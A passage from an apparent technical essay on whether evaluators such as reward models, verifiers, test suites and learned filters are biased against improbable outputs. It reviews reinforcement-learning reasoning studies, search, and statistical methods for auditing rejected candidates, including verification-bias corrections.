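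Pass@k can reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers on some of the hardest problems. On one set, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found the pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes a test suite.

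They sampled at a low temperature with top-p filtering, which removes unlikely tokens. The results are strong evidence about solutions that a base model writes once in a few hundred attempts under those settings, but much weaker evidence about solutions as improbable as one in a million.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that such limits come from stopping training too early. They trained for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current one. They report reasoning strategies that the base model didn't find even with extensive sampling.

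Replacing the reference model can't explain this by itself, at least in the ideal case. If each of m rounds reaches its optimum with the same reward, the result is

$$\pi_m(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{m\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the same as training once with β divided by m, and two equally good answers keep their original probability ratio. If the strategies are new, they must come from what the model learns between rounds and applies to other problems.

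Cai and colleagues had a model try each problem 256 times to find those it rarely or never solved. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models of about 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

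That result is useful in practice, but it partly supports Yue and colleagues, who had found that learning from a stronger model's answers can extend what a model can solve, because the new ideas in Cai and colleagues' experiment may have come from the teacher. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that training mostly makes the base model more reliable where it already succeeds, but may produce new behavior near the edge of its ability.

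Part of the dispute is about what "beyond the base model" means. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so in one sense nothing is beyond it. If training raises the probability of a correct proof from one in ten million to one in ten, the proof was already possible, but only now can a mathematician expect to get it in practice.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the verdicts taught the model anything. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and colleagues, reports that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model for wrong answers raised its score by about 24 points. Random rewards raised it slightly less, and rewards for correct answers raised it about five points more. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly failed to improve Llama and Olmo models.

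In theory, random rewards should do nothing, because every output gets the same reward on average. The factor exp(r/β) then cancels, and the optimum is the reference model. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to a detail of GRPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. The limit affects probable and improbable tokens differently, which on balance strengthens the model's existing tendencies. One useful tendency of this Qwen model was to write short programs as part of its reasoning, and training raised the share of answers with such code from 65% to over 90%.

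Wu and colleagues offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), after finding signs that Qwen models had already seen the benchmark's problems. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Both explanations may be partly true, and in both, training brings out something the model already had. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control when testing whether a verifier has taught a model something new.

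### Reaching an improbable output in steps

An output can be extremely improbable as a whole even though each step towards it is fairly likely once the previous one is in place. Say a good program needs four unusual changes, and the model proposes each of them in one attempt out of 100. It will make all four at once about once in 100 million attempts. If the score improves after each change, a search program can keep the first improvement, show it to the model and ask for another. It then needs about 100 attempts per change, or 400 in total. For steps with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the expected numbers of attempts are

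$$\text{all at once: } \frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m} \qquad\qquad \text{step by step: } \frac{1}{p_1} + \frac{1}{p_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{p_m}$$

AlphaEvolve made 15 edits to its matrix program without changing the model's weights. Each prompt contained an improved program, which made the next improvement much more probable than if the model had started from scratch.

A right-or-wrong verdict would give the search no guidance until the last of the four changes, since the first three would all score zero. A graded score can also fail to guide the search if two of the changes help only in combination. The search then has to find both at once, which takes about 10,000 attempts, or keep some programs that haven't improved yet, as AlphaEvolve does.

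As with laboratory hits, errors in the score matter more when real improvements are rare. If an evaluator wrongly scores 1% of useless changes as improvements, about half of the apparent improvements in this example are false.

A bias against unusual work can slow a search or make it fail. Evaluator B, from the earlier example, accepted only 30% of good improbable outputs. If it rejected them at random, a good change would eventually get through, and the search would need about 1,330 attempts instead of 400. But a biased evaluator probably rejects the same strange change every time, in which case more attempts would not help.

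Developers can also train a model on what a search finds. AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the moves its own search selected, so a move that took many simulations to find became more probable in later games. Fine-tuning a language model on programs found by a search should have a similar effect, but if the programs are few and alike, the model may repeat them.

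## Checking an evaluator for dependence on likelihood

Developers should test an evaluator for a bias against improbable outputs before they use it to guide a search or training run. The test below needs the generator's probabilities and a stronger check than the evaluator, such as a thorough test suite if the evaluator only reads code.

1. Collect many outputs for each of a set of prompts, and use the stronger check to label each one good or bad.
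2. Compute each output's log-likelihood under the generator, given its prompt.
3. Sort the good outputs into likelihood bands and compare the share that the evaluator accepts in each band. Do the same for the bad ones.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the verdict from merit, likelihood and length together.
5. Repeat all this with an evaluator trained in the same way on a different base model.

### Finding good outputs that the generator rarely writes

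Detecting a gap between 90% and 80% acceptance takes about 200 good outputs in each band. If 2% of improbable outputs are good, as in the example with evaluators A and B, finding 200 good ones takes about 10,000 checks. Larger gaps take fewer. Evaluator B accepted 95% of good familiar outputs and 30% of good improbable ones, and ten good outputs in each band would usually be enough to detect that difference.

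Correct solutions by people or unrelated models are easier to obtain, and the generator will assign low probability to some of them. Renaming the variables in a correct program also produces an improbable solution, but this tests only how the evaluator treats odd wording. The evaluator may treat a strange algorithm differently.

The stronger check can also be wrong. In *KernelAudit* (2026), validators for model-written GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips) each rejected between 9 and 21 of 172 correct kernels. Model-written test suites can be much worse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because they enforced requirements that weren't in the task.

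To fix this, they discarded any suite that rejected a solution known to be correct. This cut the false rejection rate from 58–92% to 5% or less, but left only 5–39% of the suites. Running a reference solution to correct the expected results left 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites. However, when Chen and colleagues tried screened suites on correct programs from outside the Qwen model family, the false rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. A suite that passes the screening can therefore still reject correct solutions more often when they are unfamiliar, so the screening set should include some unusual solutions.

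False rejections also tend to cluster. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests model-written verifiers for AI agents, found that about 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. Such a verifier treats likely and unlikely outputs alike. But if its task happens to have more unlikely outputs than other tasks, rejection rates pooled over all tasks will suggest a bias against unlikely outputs. Comparing outputs for the same task is safer, and 100 rejections by one broken verifier should be treated as closer to one observation than to 100.

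### Comparing the verdicts

The likelihood should come from the generator's probabilities before top-p filtering, because filtering sets the probability of discarded tokens to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Plain log-likelihood per token suits this test better than the panel-relative measure used by Fein and colleagues, which subtracts the familiarity that models have in common. If a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, another model's can be used instead, but a poor substitute will usually make a dependence look weaker than it is.

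Comparing acceptance rates across bands shows whether good outputs fare equally well. The regression can also separate the two faults that evaluator B had:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{reject})} = a_x + b\,M + c\,L + d\,ML + e\,n$$

Here a_x is a baseline for each prompt, M is 1 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones, L is the likelihood and n is the length. Conditional independence requires c and d to be zero. If we ignore prompts and length for B, and let L be 1 for familiar outputs and 0 for improbable ones, then c is 2.4, so familiarity multiplies a bad output's odds of acceptance by 11. Since d is 1.4, the factor for good outputs is 44. The positive c means that B has a lower threshold for familiar outputs, and the positive d means that it is also worse at telling good from bad when an output is improbable.

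The formula assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with likelihood. This may not hold, because the crowdworkers who rated GPT-2's text preferred likelier text only up to a point. The bands help to check the assumption.

### Length, style and wrong labels

Even a large c doesn't prove that likelihood itself affects the verdict. Length is another possible cause, as it was with the HelpSteer ratings, and including length in the regression removes only the linear part of its effect. It is better to vary length while keeping the answer the same, as Fein and colleagues did when they had a model pad correct mathematics solutions from an average of 171 words to 477.

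Matching can also control for the difficulty of the question. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched control, about half of the earlier findings of self-preference lost statistical significance. To test for dependence on likelihood, one can take two correct answers to the same question, one likely and one unlikely, and have the evaluator compare each with the same wrong answer. If it picks the likely answer more often than the unlikely one, the difference can't be due to the question or the wrong answer.

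Style is harder to control. A language model can rewrite all the outputs in one style, but this changes their likelihoods, which must then be recomputed. The rewriting may also turn a strange idea into an ordinary one, so someone has to check that each rewrite keeps the original idea.

Errors in the merit labels can make a fair evaluator look badly biased. Suppose the stronger check mislabels 5% of outputs at random. Evaluator A judges the same 2,000 outputs as before and accepts 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, whatever their likelihood.

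| | Familiar | Improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs labeled good | 570 | 19 |
| Bad outputs labeled good | 20 | 49 |
| Share of these that A accepts | 87% | 29% |

On these labels, A looks about as biased as B, because only 29% of the improbable outputs labeled good are actually good, and A correctly rejects the rest. A second check of everything labeled good, with the same error rate but independent errors, would raise that share to about 80%.

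Collecting more data doesn't help. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that larger samples make false findings more likely when a confounder is measured imprecisely, because even a spurious association becomes statistically clear. In the paper's simulation, hot weather causes both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. If researchers control for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the temperature, a spurious link between ice cream and deaths remains significant in 92% of runs. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that estimate the measurement error explicitly. For model outputs, rechecking the improbable "good" ones by a different method is probably more convincing.

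The opposite error occurs when the labels share the evaluator's bias, as they may in studies that compare language-model judges with human raters.

### Changing the base model

The last step helps find the source of a dependence. It requires evaluators that went through the same training pipeline but started from different base models, such as three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, one from the Llama family and two from Qwen. The most useful outputs are good ones to which the base models assign different likelihoods. If each evaluator favors the outputs that its own base model rates as more likely, the preference probably comes from the base models.

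If both evaluators prefer the same outputs, the cause could be the raters, text that both base models learned from, or some merit that the labels don't reflect. Training on new preferences from different raters would help distinguish these explanations. Each version also needs several training runs, because two evaluators built on the same base model can differ by chance.

Changing a prompted judge's base model replaces the judge itself, so its skill changes too and the comparison is less informative. A test suite has no base model, but if a language model wrote it, a model from another family can write a second suite for comparison.

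### Rejections that nobody checks

A learned filter that costs little to run often selects which outputs get an expensive check. A laboratory might use a reward model to select 500 of 10,000 proposed molecules, then test only those. The test results show how many of the 500 are good, but not how many good molecules the model rejected.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if their blood test result is above a threshold, so doctors know little about cancers in men with lower results. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

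Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction applies the rates in each group to the whole group:

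$$\frac{100 \times \tfrac{50}{75}}{100 \times \tfrac{50}{75} + 400 \times \tfrac{5}{40}} = \frac{66.7}{116.7} = 57\%$$

This assumes that within each group, the people who have a biopsy are typical of those who don't. A chemist who rescues the most promising rejects breaks this assumption, because the share of good ones among them is a poor guide to the share among the rest. The estimate also depends heavily on a few cases. With two cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%.

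If nobody checks any rejects, no correction is possible. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. Any set of results on accepted items would be the same whether all the rejects were bad or all were good, so the results can't rule out either case.

### Auditing a sample of rejects

Suppose the filter's 500 molecules include 40 good ones. The laboratory draws 300 of the 9,500 rejects at random, tests them and finds three good ones. That rate implies that the filter missed 9,500 × 3/300 = 95 good molecules. The filter's recall, the share of all good molecules that it kept, is therefore 40/(40 + 95), or about 30%.

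The estimate is rough because it rests on only three good molecules. An exact 95% confidence interval for three in 300 is 0.21% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 275 missed molecules, so recall could be between 13% and 67%. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, would include negative numbers of missed molecules. If the laboratory tested 1,200 rejects and found 12 good ones, the range for recall would narrow to roughly 19% to 45%.

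Even if the audit had found no good molecules among the 300, up to 1% of the rejects could still be good at 95% confidence, which again allows for about 94 missed molecules. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid audit, however it chooses which rejects to check, needs a number of checks roughly proportional to N/m to rule out m missed items among N rejects. The audit also applies only to the filter it tested. Once developers use the three good molecules it found to improve the filter, they need a fresh sample to measure the new one.

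Two 2026 studies audited rejections by language models. *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document retrieval, used a model to filter first pieces of information and then questions. Eight researchers checked samples of what each filter accepted and rejected. They judged that 51 of 120 rejected pieces of information and 59 of 120 rejected questions were sound. This loss was partly deliberate, since a flawed question harms a benchmark more than a missing one does. In a search for novel outputs, losing a good output is usually worse than keeping a flawed one.

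*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) used a model to screen papers for a literature review. Running the same model again on 2,497 rejected papers turned up 25 relevant ones. The researchers then sampled 150 of the 2,343 papers the model had rejected twice and found that 12 were relevant. If the sample were representative, about 187 of the 2,343 would be relevant. The true number is probably lower, because the sample included a larger share of the papers the model was less sure about.

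Neither audit grouped its sample by likelihood, so the audits show that filters reject good items but not whether the filters reject unlikely good items more often than likely ones.

### Dividing the budget between likely and unlikely candidates

To check whether the filter's recall depends on likelihood, the laboratory has to audit likely and unlikely rejects separately. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,500 rejects are fairly likely under the generator and 3% of them are good, while the other 7,500 are unlikely and 0.5% of them are good. The filter then missed about 60 good molecules in the first group and 38 in the second. If 36 of the 40 good molecules it kept were likely ones, its recall is 38% for likely candidates and about 10% for unlikely ones.

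The best split of the audit depends on its purpose. For the most precise estimate of the total number missed, the number of checks in each group h should be proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where N_h is the size of the group and p_h is a rough guess at the share that is good. With 300 checks, this gives about 118 to the likely rejects and 182 to the unlikely ones. But 182 checks at a rate of 0.5% will find about one good molecule, and 40% of the time they will find none. That is far too few to measure recall for unlikely candidates, since finding even ten good ones takes about 2,000 checks.

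A second filter that works differently can reduce the testing needed. Suppose it ranks the 7,500 unlikely rejects, and the laboratory tests 150 of its top 500 and 150 of the other 7,000, chosen at random from each group. In the estimate, each good molecule found in the top 500 then counts as 500/150, or about 3.3, molecules, and each one found in the rest counts as about 47. If the second filter ranks well, most of the good molecules found will come from the top 500, and the estimate will be more precise. The estimate is still correct on average if the filter is useless, but it is less precise.

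A laboratory that only wants good molecules should spend most of its budget where they are common. In this example, checking likely rejects finds six times as many good molecules per check as checking unlikely ones, so checking unlikely rejects is worthwhile only if a good unlikely molecule is worth more than six good likely ones. It still makes sense to reserve a fixed part of the budget for randomly chosen rejects, because otherwise nobody will notice if the filter gets worse.

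### Where no test exists

For research proposals or fiction, the stronger check has to be better human judgment. A panel of experts can score a mixture of accepted and rejected outputs without knowing the filter's decisions or one another's scores. They can also choose between a likely and an unlikely output for the same prompt in blind comparisons. The panel can find outputs that the filter rejected but careful readers would have accepted. Its members may still favor the same kinds of outputs as the filter, especially if they use the same criteria, as the researchers who checked the filters in *RARE* did.

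This can make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a panel had judged the outputs in the molecule example, recognizing 80% of the good ones that the filter accepted but only 50% of the stranger good ones that it rejected. Correcting for the panel's misses raises the number of good outputs accepted from 40 to 50 and the estimated number rejected from 95 to 190, so recall is 21%, not 30%. The organizers can estimate how many good outputs a panel misses by secretly including some already shown to be good in another way.

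An organization can rely less on first impressions by storing its evaluator's verdicts, funding a few rejected proposals at random, and comparing the verdicts with the results years later. Random choice matters because otherwise only rejected proposals with determined supporters would get a trial. The evaluator will probably be obsolete by then, but raters may still have the habits that shaped it.

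Discoveries made after a model's training data ends give faster answers. The test is to describe the original idea without its outcome, mix it with ideas from the same period that failed, and see whether the evaluator ranks the successful one higher. The generator's likelihoods show which of the successes were improbable. Three things can spoil the result:

- The evaluator may have learned the outcome from a later update or a web search.
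- The description may contain hindsight.
- Failed ideas are hard to find, because researchers seldom publish them.

Someone also had to fund the work behind these discoveries, and a journal usually had to accept it, so good ideas that people rejected are mostly missing from the record. An evaluator could do well on every discovery in the set and still reject the kinds of good ideas that human reviewers reject.
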